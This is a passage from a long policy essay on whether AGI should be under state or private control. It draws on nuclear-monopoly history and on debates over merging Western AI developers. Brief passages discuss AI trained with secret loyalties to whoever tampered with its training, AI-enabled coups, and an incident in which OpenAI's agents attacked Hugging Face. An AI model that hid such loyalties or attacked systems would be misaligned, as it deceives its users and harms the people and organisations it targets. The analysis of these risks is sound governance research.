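Industry leaders take the possibility of nationalisation seriously. According to SoylentNews, Sam Altman said during Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, warned that companies will provoke nationalisation if they take white-collar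 jobs while refusing to help the military. On the left, Ackerman (2026) objects in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* to leaving what he calls a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

### Tested limits on power

Aschenbrenner thinks a democracy's existing ways of restraining people who command overwhelming force are a good reason to give it charge of superintelligence. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who distrusted plans to replace institutions that worked. The American military could seize power, but courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have held it back for more than two centuries, and nobody proposes giving companies nuclear weapons to restrain the president. AI companies' special rules, he says, "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably when OpenAI's board failed to remove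 Altman.

Forethought adds that a government has far more legitimacy than a company to exercise political power, and that democracy is the best way yet tried of governing such power. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI.

The American system of checks and balances looks much sturdier than a company's board, but it has worked less well in wartime. In 1942 the government began forcing about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes into camps. The Supreme Court upheld the removals 6–3 in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Aschenbrenner expects managing superintelligence to be like fighting a war, and judges and legislators have been least willing to stand up to a president during wars.

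Secrecy weakens the limits further, because people can't challenge what they don't know about. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to government surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it couldn't prove that anyone was spying on them. A secret AGI project would be just as hard to take to court. Aschenbrenner wants to involve Congress and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials. This would avoid the extreme secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which even the vice president didn't know about, but senators would still have to rely largely on what those officials told them.

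Courts may also be too slow. Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. If AI capability doubled every month, it would grow nearly a hundredfold in that time. On regulation, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) similarly argues that the faster AI advances, the more depends on the values and competence of the particular people in key positions. That applies to officials as much as to executives, so an intelligence explosion would reduce the advantage that Aschenbrenner sees in government.

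### Keeping the weights from spies

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a national project might work, claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all of America's leading AI developers. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence. The government could vet researchers, monitor them constantly, make them work in secure rooms and guard the data centres. He thinks this added security alone justifies a state project, because a thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards its developer had planned.

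But governments lose secrets too. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, took a huge collection of its classified files in 2013. In 2015, the US government discovered that hackers had stolen the background-check records of 21.5 million people, a theft officials linked to China. The study itself warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

A government can also protect a developer without deciding what the developer builds. Lockheed Martin and Anthropic have both been cleared to handle military secrets while remaining private companies. The threat of theft is a strong reason for the government to guard the weights, but it does little to justify letting the government write the AI's instructions.

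### Intervening early or late

Aschenbrenner and Forethought both expect the government to take over once AGI is close. *AI wars*, a July 2026 column in the Hindustan Times, suggests that if the companies succeed, Washington may insist on monopolising their most powerful models for safety and geopolitical reasons. If so, the government has good reason to start early. Officials would have a couple of years to improve security, learn how the technology works and agree on a chain of command. If they waited for a crisis, they would have to do all this at once, possibly after a rival had stolen the weights.

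The dispute with Anthropic is stronger evidence that a government will act hastily than that it will take over an AI company. Hegseth acted within days, but he bought AI from Anthropic's competitors and didn't try to run the company.

Even if a takeover is likely, the government could prepare for it without starting an AGI project. Congress could pass a law now that sets out when a president may take over a developer and when the powers would expire. The law could also specify who would command the developer's AI after a takeover and which judges and legislators could see the AI's instructions. This would make a late intervention less chaotic without giving the government control of AGI any sooner.

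A state project would also be expensive. The AI industry's yearly spending on infrastructure is already close to a seventh of the federal budget. Investors provide the money because they expect customers to pay for the results. A project that kept its best AI secret would lose those customers, and taxpayers would have to make up the difference. Aschenbrenner himself is not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thinks the alternative is worse.

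### Rulers who no longer need people

If a government misuses AGI, only its own people or other countries can stop it, whereas a company is subject to a stronger government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, explains why the people might lose that ability.

Rulers have always needed many soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and they have little power if these people refuse. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers held back, and within hours 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power, or refuse to give it up, without persuading anyone to help.

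Davidson and his colleagues identify three things that would make this more likely, one of which is AI that is loyal to an institution's leader instead of to the law. Such AI is more dangerous under state control because a government already has an army, a police force and ministries in which to install it. A president could install it one department at a time and present the change as modernisation. A chief executive could make a company's AI equally obedient, but would still need to gain control of an army.

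An AI might also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users while serving whoever had tampered with its training. The danger is greater under private control if the company supplies the armed forces, because the generals would depend on a model that someone else had trained. In a state project, government inspectors could watch the training, but an official might tamper with it, and secrecy would keep out the independent researchers most likely to notice.

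The remaining danger is that only a few people have access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Companies create this risk whenever they hold back their best models, but they usually want to release them because they make money by selling AI. A government can keep a model secret for as long as it likes. State control may therefore be riskier over years, although private control may be riskier for a few months at a time.

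The three authors recommend training AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties, and giving several groups access to the most capable models. In a state project, Congress and the courts could have their own copies of these models, so that the president's staff weren't the only people with superintelligent advice.

Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) relies even more on the models. The libertarian magazine opposes giving the government control of AI and wants developers to build respect for liberty into their models, much as privacy activists built encryption to protect people from surveillance. But people who use encryption hold their own keys, whereas whoever holds an AI's weights can retrain it, so a government that had them could remove any values it disliked. The D.C. Circuit has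 already ruled that a company's decision to train its model to refuse certain tasks can make the company a supply chain risk. That will discourage developers from building AI that would refuse to join a coup.

### The dual veto

Bostrom argues that a regulated company offers the protection of "a kind of dual veto", because the company and the government must both agree before the company's AI does something drastic. A board could refuse to help a president crush the opposition, and the government could stop a chief executive from doing the same. In a state project, the government's consent would be enough. He adds that a company operates within civil society, which is more open than a project run by the security services.

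Suppose, for illustration, that a company and a government must both approve each use, and each would approve one harmful use in five. If they judge independently, both will approve only one in 25. If the company automatically follows the government half the time, that rises to three in 25, and if it always does, its veto adds no protection. Requiring both to approve also blocks some good uses. If each independently approves nine good uses out of ten, both will approve only about eight.

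How independently the company can judge depends on how much it needs the government. The US government owns none of Lockheed Martin, but it is the main customer, vets the staff and posts inspectors in the factories. A company in that position has little to gain by refusing the government. Bostrom accepts that rapid progress in AI might require "an unusually close coupling" between company and government, with officials working inside the company or even a formal partnership. The dual veto would then be weakest during an intelligence explosion, when people would most need it.

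After the attacks of September 2001, American phone companies had to decide whether to help with government surveillance. AT&T, a major government contractor, helped the National Security Agency collect Americans' communications without warrants. Qwest, a smaller company, refused to hand over its customers' call records because the agency had no court order. The surveillance went ahead without Qwest, and in 2008 Congress protected the cooperating companies from lawsuits.

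Anthropic's refusal in 2026 had a similarly limited effect, because the Department of War could turn to OpenAI. OpenAI says it can also refuse. According to SoylentNews, when asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the military access to an AGI, its head of national security partnerships, Katherine Mulligan, said no: "We control which models we deploy." But the government could still threaten OpenAI with the same measures it used against Anthropic.

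A veto would block much more if only one company had AGI, though the government would then be more likely to seize that company. Reason reports that Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, complained even about Claude, saying the military had come to depend on one provider that wanted to impose its policy preferences. His complaint has some merit, because a board that refuses to help a president crush the opposition could also refuse to help an elected government defend the country.

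The dual veto works best when a company can afford to refuse a government, as Anthropic could because it had many other customers. Even then, once a company has installed a model on a government's own computers, it may be able to withhold only the next version.

### Voters at home and people abroad

A change from private to state control would remove fewer checks in China than in the United States, because Chinese companies already have little power to refuse the government. But an American state project would start with elections, a free press and independent courts around it, while a Chinese one would have little to restrain it except the officials and soldiers who carried out its orders.

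Even that restraint can matter a great deal. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A dictator with AGI might not need to worry about whether the police would shoot. AGI could therefore make existing dictatorships much harder to overthrow, as well as help create new ones. A project that begins in a democracy also may not stay under democratic control.

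For people in other countries, it matters less whether the government in charge is a democracy.

| Who controls AGI | What could restrain them at home | What could restrain them abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A company in a democracy | Regulators, courts, staff and competitors | Its host government, foreign regulators and the loss of foreign customers |
| A democratic government | Voters, courts, legislators, and officials who refuse orders | Allies, rivals' weapons, and voters who care about foreigners |
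| An autocratic government | Officials and soldiers who refuse orders | Allies and rivals' weapons |

American voters could punish a president who used AGI against them, but people in Brazil or Kenya could not. Bostrom calculates that a national American project would leave out 95.8% of humanity. Indians were in a similar position after Parliament took control from the East India Company, because their new rulers answered to voters in Britain.

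American law already gives foreigners less protection from surveillance than it gives Americans. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Anthropic's contract similarly ruled out mass surveillance of Americans but not of anyone else. In that case, a dual veto gave foreigners no extra protection, because neither the company nor the government was trying to protect them.

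A company has a commercial reason to treat foreigners well, since they can stop buying from it and their governments can shut it out of their markets. This gives foreigners some influence under private control, though the company's host government could override it by banning exports. Under state control, foreigners would lose even this influence if the project didn't need their money. Voters might also want to keep the benefits of AGI for themselves, and an accountable government would have to listen to them.

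Forethought wants any government-led project to share major benefits with other countries and credibly reassure them that it won't violate their sovereignty. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States and its allies promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that agree not to build their own. Such promises are hard to believe. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States pledged to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil, and in 2014 Russia annexed Crimea. A democracy may keep its promises more reliably, but a new president can reverse a predecessor's commitments, as Trump did when he abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

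## What the American nuclear monopoly shows

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States could build an atomic bomb. It tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. This monopoly gave the United States surprisingly little power over other countries, which matters because people who want the American government to run an AGI project often take the bomb as their model.

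### How the bomb came under state control

President Franklin Roosevelt approved the full Manhattan Project in December 1942. The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts this at a little under 1% of the war's total cost, or about $30 billion in 2012 money. AI companies now spend more than that on infrastructure every month.

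The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover was so high that about half a million people, or one in 250 Americans, had worked on the project by August 1945.

Private companies did most of the building. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army, persuaded the chemical company DuPont to make plutonium. DuPont, still stung by accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War, took a fee of one dollar above its costs, offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the engineering firm Stone & Webster built a uranium enrichment plant, Westinghouse made some of the equipment, and Tennessee Eastman ran the plant. None of these companies owned the bombs or had a say in how the government used them.

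About 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, the fissile materials for the bombs. Oak Ridge alone had cost $1.19 billion by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%.

Hardly anyone in Congress knew it was funding the atomic bomb. At first, officials took the money from funds for the Army's engineers and from a budget line called "expediting production". In a War Department memo, Patterson (1945) says they mentioned the project to a House subcommittee only in general terms and in secret sessions. In 1944, they needed another $800 million and told seven or eight lawmakers, who hid the money under the same budget line, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. When the Speaker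 of the House, Sam Rayburn, caught one of these lawmakers talking to a journalist, he told the journalist that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the journalist kept quiet.

The Department of Energy's history calls this secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions without worrying about ordinary politics. That freedom from politics also makes the Manhattan Project a poor precedent for democratic control of AGI. Anthropic had to publish its computing commitments before it could sell shares to the public, but a government could hide an AGI project's budget from most of the people who voted for it.

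### The Atomic Energy Acts

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the wartime arrangement permanent but transferred control from the Army to a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in January 1947. The act gave the government ownership of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. It banned patents on atomic weapons and cancelled existing patents, with compensation. Information about making bombs or fissile material became secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a scientist with no government job.

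Congress could do this cheaply because the government already owned the plants and nobody was selling atomic energy to the public. Taking over today's AI developers would be far more expensive and would disrupt their customers.

Britain lost more than American industry did. British scientists had shown in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and some of them later worked at Los Alamos. In 1943 Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. A year later they agreed to keep cooperating after the war. But these agreements were secret, and the 1946 act stopped the American government from sharing what it knew. The act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that Congress would not have passed it if members had seen the 1943 agreement. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948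 and tested its own bomb in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under a government licence and to patent civilian inventions. It also allowed the government to share civilian technology with other countries. The government kept ownership of reactor fuel until 1964, and it has never given up control of nuclear weapons.

### Four years with the only bombs

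The American arsenal was tiny for most of the monopoly. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behaviour in those years, gives these estimates.

| Year | American bombs | Combined power (thousands of tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

On average, the number of American bombs doubled every seven and a half months, about as fast as the length of coding tasks that AI could complete in METR's original trend. But the United States started with so few that it had only 13 in 1947.

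President Harry Truman first offered to give up the monopoly, on American terms. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear plants. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations, in which no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The plan won ten votes in the UN's atomic energy commission that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

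*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Researchers blame the Baruch Plan's failure on Cold War tensions, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A RAND study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The suspicion was reasonable, because if the plan had collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build a bomb. But within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, so a fairer offer might have failed too.

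The monopoly also didn't stop the Soviet Union from confronting the United States over Berlin. In June 1948 the Soviets cut the roads, railways and waterways linking the city's western sectors to western Germany, hoping to prevent the Western powers from creating a West German state. The Western powers supplied the sectors by air. The United States sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, but none could carry an atomic bomb, and the Soviets probably knew it. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the plans for a West German state.

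Three months later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Wellerstein cites an estimate that the Soviet programme employed about 600,000 people. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, had given Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the country still had to find uranium and build reactors.

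### Why the monopoly gave so little power

The United States would have had trouble using the few bombs it had. From 1946 to mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and those aircraft couldn't reach the Soviet Union without bases abroad. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit the target. Half the simulated bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away.

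The Soviet Union could deter an American attack by threatening to invade western Europe. Its army had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could field roughly ten in Europe. American planners thought the Soviets could overrun the continent in two to six months. The United States would then have bombed Soviet industry while raising an army to retake Europe, much as it had in the Second World War. Stalin had little reason to make concessions, because the United States would probably have lost its allies if it had carried out its threat.

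Truman was also reluctant to use the bomb again. He kept the weapons out of military hands and told his defence secretary he prayed he would never have to decide to use them, though he would if necessary. Some prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted, but Truman never adopted the idea.

Uncertainty made the monopoly harder to exploit. Few American officials knew how many bombs the country had, which made planning difficult, and nobody knew how long the monopoly would last. Stalin tried to make the Americans doubt that threats would work, saying publicly that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Privately he feared the bombs, and he strengthened Moscow's air defences.

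The military explanations are the most convincing of these, because they would have applied under any president. Truman's restraint is harder to judge, since he never had an arsenal that could have won a war on its own. His conduct is therefore weak evidence of what a president would do with AGI that could disarm other countries without bloodshed.

The monopoly probably still had some effect. The Soviet Union withdrew from Iran in 1946, dropped its demands on Turkey, and let the Berlin airlift continue when it could have jammed the aircraft's radar. The historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. There is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the bomb in their decisions over Berlin, and they had other reasons for caution. If Holloway is right,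 the bomb did more to discourage war than to win concessions, and a monopoly on AGI might do the same.

### From one nuclear state to nine

Britain, France and China had the bomb by 1964, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea followed. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that most countries weighed the advantages and drawbacks of nuclear weapons and decided against building them.

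The United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of much more powerful weapons, until neither could attack the other without risking its own destruction. Fearon expects this deterrence to survive AGI. Once both countries were vulnerable, they also shared an interest in keeping the bomb from spreading.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, turned that interest into a bargain. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to work towards disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and got access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

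The RAND study in Hatz's review argues that this bargain succeeded, unlike the Baruch Plan, because the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. If the same is true of AGI, a country with a clear lead will struggle to reach an agreement. Its rivals will suspect a trick, and it will have little reason to offer them better terms.

### How far the comparison with AGI holds

| | Nuclear weapons | AGI |
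|---|---|---|
| Who builds it first | A government, using contractors | Probably a company |
| Civilian uses | Mostly electricity, years later | Nearly all cognitive work, from the start |
| Copying | Stolen designs still require years of building | Stolen weights work at once, given enough chips |
| Detection | Tests leave radioactive fallout | Data centres are visible, but what they compute is not |
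| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Self-improvement | None | AI can speed up AI research |

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for policy. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that it has no input as easy to control as enriched uranium, and that its value rises gradually with performance, whereas a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't.

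Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by revealing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The monopoly years also weaken Horowitz and Kahn's last point, because in one respect the value of nuclear weapons rose gradually too. One bomb may be enough to deter an invasion, but the United States needed many more, and the aircraft to deliver them, before it could hope to win a war with them.

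Their argument about civilian uses is stronger. Less than a tenth of the world's energy comes from nuclear power, so governments could restrict nuclear technology without holding back most of the economy. The 1954 act could also separate civilian reactors from weapons, because most power stations use uranium that is far too weakly enriched for a bomb. But the same AI model might write advertisements and plan air raids. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that inspectors would need to see both military and commercial secrets to tell AI's military uses from its civilian ones.

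AI is also much easier to copy than the bomb was. Fuchs and Hall could pass on the bomb's design, but most of the cost was in the plants, which the Soviet Union had to build for itself. A spy who steals model weights gets the finished product. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. The nuclear monopoly lasted 49 months. China's best models are only months behind America's, so an American monopoly on AGI might be much shorter unless AI progress sped up sharply.

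Detection was harder in the 1940s than the comparison usually assumes. On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane picked up fallout from the Soviet test. But a CIA memo dated 20 September, written before analysts had spread the news, still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* calls American efforts to track the Soviet programme a complete failure. An AGI project might never do anything as conspicuous as a nuclear test, so a rival could learn of it even later. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, is more hopeful that inspectors could verify an AI agreement if they focused on chips.

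The Americans also overestimated their control of uranium. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up a trust to buy the world's supply of the ore, and Groves believed the Soviet Union had very little of good quality. The Soviets found what they needed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and their own territory. Advanced chips are harder to replace because making them takes machines and skills that only a few companies have. But Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and smugglers already get chips past export controls. The failure of the uranium trust is a reason not to assume that chip controls will last, though they could still delay rivals by years.

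*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that rules like those for nuclear technology may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The leading models already meet the last two conditions, but that may change if better algorithms let people build dangerous AI with far fewer chips.

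The most important difference between AGI and nuclear weapons is that AGI might improve itself. Bombs didn't help anyone build better bombs, so the Soviet Union could catch up by repeating what the Americans had done. A lead in AI might widen by itself if the leader's AI did the AI research. The monopoly years are therefore a good guide to a world in which AGI progresses steadily and rivals follow, but a poor one to an intelligence explosion.

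### Lessons for state control

A government with AGI might have to wait until it had the weapons to exploit it, as the United States had to wait until it had enough bombers and trained crews to deliver its atomic bombs. If the government boasted about its AGI in the meantime, it might only frighten its rivals into building their own, as Hiroshima frightened Stalin.

Britain's experience should worry allies who expect a share in an American project. The president had promised cooperation, and Congress ended it without knowing about the promise. A published treaty would be safer, though a later government could still withdraw from it.

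State control also left the people who built the bomb with almost no influence over its use. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused detailed, public terms of surrender. Groves delayed the petition, and Truman apparently never saw it. The Chicago scientists could not object in public, as Google's staff did to Project Maven, because they were working on a secret wartime project. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, also cited in Hatz's review, warn that secrecy can damage a government's deliberations and the trust it needs to cooperate with others.

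### Lessons for private control

Nuclear history is less useful for understanding private control, because no company has ever owned a bomb or decided whether to use one. DuPont handed its plutonium works to General Electric in 1946 because it had promised to leave the business. AI companies have a strong reason to stay, since AGI would be worth far more to them than plutonium was to DuPont.

DuPont's role shows that a government can use a company's skills without letting the company decide how the product is used. It would be harder to get an AI company to accept those terms in peacetime, when it has shareholders and other customers to satisfy.

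Civilian nuclear power offers a more useful precedent. Companies own reactors, but they need a licence to run them, and regulators can inspect the plants and shut them down. Some researchers want AI developers to prove in advance that their models' risks fall below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. Hatz finds the work on domestic regulation quite optimistic about adapting such methods to AI. These methods are much less useful against a foreign developer, which can ignore another country's regulator.

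Even when they could get licences, companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident could have bankrupted them. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a single accident to about $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. Insurers might be as reluctant to cover a catastrophe caused by AGI as they were to cover a reactor accident. A government that agreed to pay for one would have a strong reason to demand a say in how the company trained and used its AI.

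## One developer or several

A country can have one AGI developer or several, under either private or state control. People who take the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI tend to treat state control and a single project as the same thing, because the government ran the Manhattan Project and no other American project was building a bomb.

| | One developer | Several developers |
|---|---|---|
| Private control | A company far ahead of all its competitors, as OpenAI briefly was in 2023 | The American developers of December 2026 |
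| State control | The merged national project that Aschenbrenner predicted | Rival government laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Livermore |

The United States founded its second nuclear weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, partly because the physicist Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The government owned and paid for both. Livermore's first two tests failed, but it later designed the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missiles. The rivalry probably produced better weapons, but it did not limit the president's power, because he commanded all the bombs whichever laboratory had designed them. Having several state AGI developers would likewise not limit the power of whoever leads the government, unless each developer answered to a different part of the government.

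### What a merger would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if the American government merged the leading developers or shut down all but one. They mostly use "Western" to mean American, because they assume only the United States and China could build AGI soon.

A merger would leave no competing Western developer to race against, so the merged project could spend longer on safety. Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies down without merging them. Competitors also have reasons to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research and sell safer products.

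Events since then suggest the pressure to race is strong. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

Merging the developers could help or hurt the US in its race with China. A country with a bigger lead has more room to slow down at the most dangerous stage, and a merged project could build that lead by pooling compute. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates were together using 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that the compute used to train leading models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, pooling would put the merged project at most 11 months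 ahead of where OpenAI would have been. The real gain would be smaller because much of this compute serves customers.

China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

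Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentration of power. The merged project would have more resources than any single company has now, and few outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would also be closer to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to six. Without competitors, it could keep its best models to itself.

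The government could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. But unlike a company that must sell its models to survive, the project would make its models available only because of a rule, which the government could later drop.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could expect more government help. It would also be a more tempting target, and it might employ more people than the companies it replaced combined. Hadshar and Davidson give the example of three companies with 100 employees each becoming one project with 1,000, which would give spies more people to recruit.

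### Why they lean against a single project

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would make a coup or a lasting dictatorship more likely. They haven't seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the limits on it. They also doubt that a merger would do much to keep AI under human control, because they expect it to intensify the race with China and think regulation could limit much of the racing at home.

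They hold this view loosely and warn against being very confident in a merger. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship in return for a slower race. They would also change their minds if only a single project could keep its weights safe, or if China proved unable to speed up.

Forethought's later note on world government leans towards a government-led project. This is compatible with Forethought's earlier position, because a government could lead two projects. But as Livermore shows, two projects under one president would do little about the concentration of power.

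Hadshar and Davidson dispute the view that a single project is inevitable, which leads some people to favour planning for one. They expect rising training costs to reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue equally and still cover their costs. They also argue that the government could get what it needs for national security through defence contracts.

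A compromise raised in the discussion of the paper would merge only part of the work. One project would do the initial training and safety tests, and more than five private companies would adapt its models and sell them. The project couldn't sell anything, so it would have no monopoly profits to spend on lobbying. This would end the race between Western developers to train bigger models, but companies would still compete for customers. However, the project would still hold the weights of the most capable models, and a president who wanted to misuse them would need to control only one organisation.

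### Another chance of disaster

In one of the long replies to the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader compares building an AGI to drawing from an urn that contains some good AIs and some catastrophic ones. If each developer has a 5% chance of drawing a catastrophic one, and the draws are independent, the total risk is 5% with one developer, 14% with three and 26% with six. The argument doesn't depend on developers racing, because each additional developer adds a draw even if they all take their time.

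The reader assumes that a good AI couldn't protect people from a bad one built a few months later, because destroying is easier than defending. Davidson answers that one good developer might save everyone by solving alignment and sharing the solution, or by proving to the others that their methods are dangerous. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The reader doubts that companies would hand such valuable secrets to competitors.

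One incident offers a little evidence for Davidson's side. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company defended itself with a less capable model, which it could do only because another developer had different rules about what its model would refuse. But those agents were far weaker than AGI. If attackers have the advantage at the level of AGI, the three projects that failed would matter more than the two that succeeded.

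The number of chances for success or failure also depends on how many models each developer trains. A single project that released a new model every month could take more risks than three cautious companies that each released one a year. If all the developers use similar methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so extra developers would add less to the chance that at least one fails, and less to the chance that at least one succeeds.

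The reader who made the comparison with an urn applies similar reasoning to theft. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one merged project. If there are instead three companies, each with a one-third chance of being robbed, the hackers will get at least one set of weights about 70% of the time. For the three companies together to be as safe as the merged project, each would have to keep its chance of being robbed down to about 21%. One of the authors replies that the government could probably give two to five projects very strong security, which would be enough even if a single project were safer.

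One author later became more worried about racing. In a follow-up comment, they still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

### Whether merging would slow progress

Other readers think the paper underestimates how much a merger would slow AI down, a view the thread credits to the researcher John Wentworth. The example is nuclear fusion, where many groups tried different designs in the 1960s until supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber, won most of the government funding. On this account, the field then spent decades scaling up one design and neglected others that might have been better. Critics reply that fusion needed better magnets and electronics anyway, so it is hard to tell whether focusing on one design slowed it down.

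The Manhattan Project is weak evidence against this view. It was fast, but hardly anyone in America had been working on a bomb before, so the government was starting an effort rather than merging successful ones. A merger of today's developers would have to combine rival teams, computer systems and research plans. A country with several companies can also expect one of them to be unusually well run, and a merged project might not be.

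Anyone who wants more time to solve alignment should count a slowdown as an advantage of merging, which the authors accept is a reasonable position, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants America to stay ahead of China. By most estimates America's lead is under a year, so a merger that delayed progress by a year would eliminate it.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument about racing into a mathematical model, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. It has these variables:

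- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than taking risks.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
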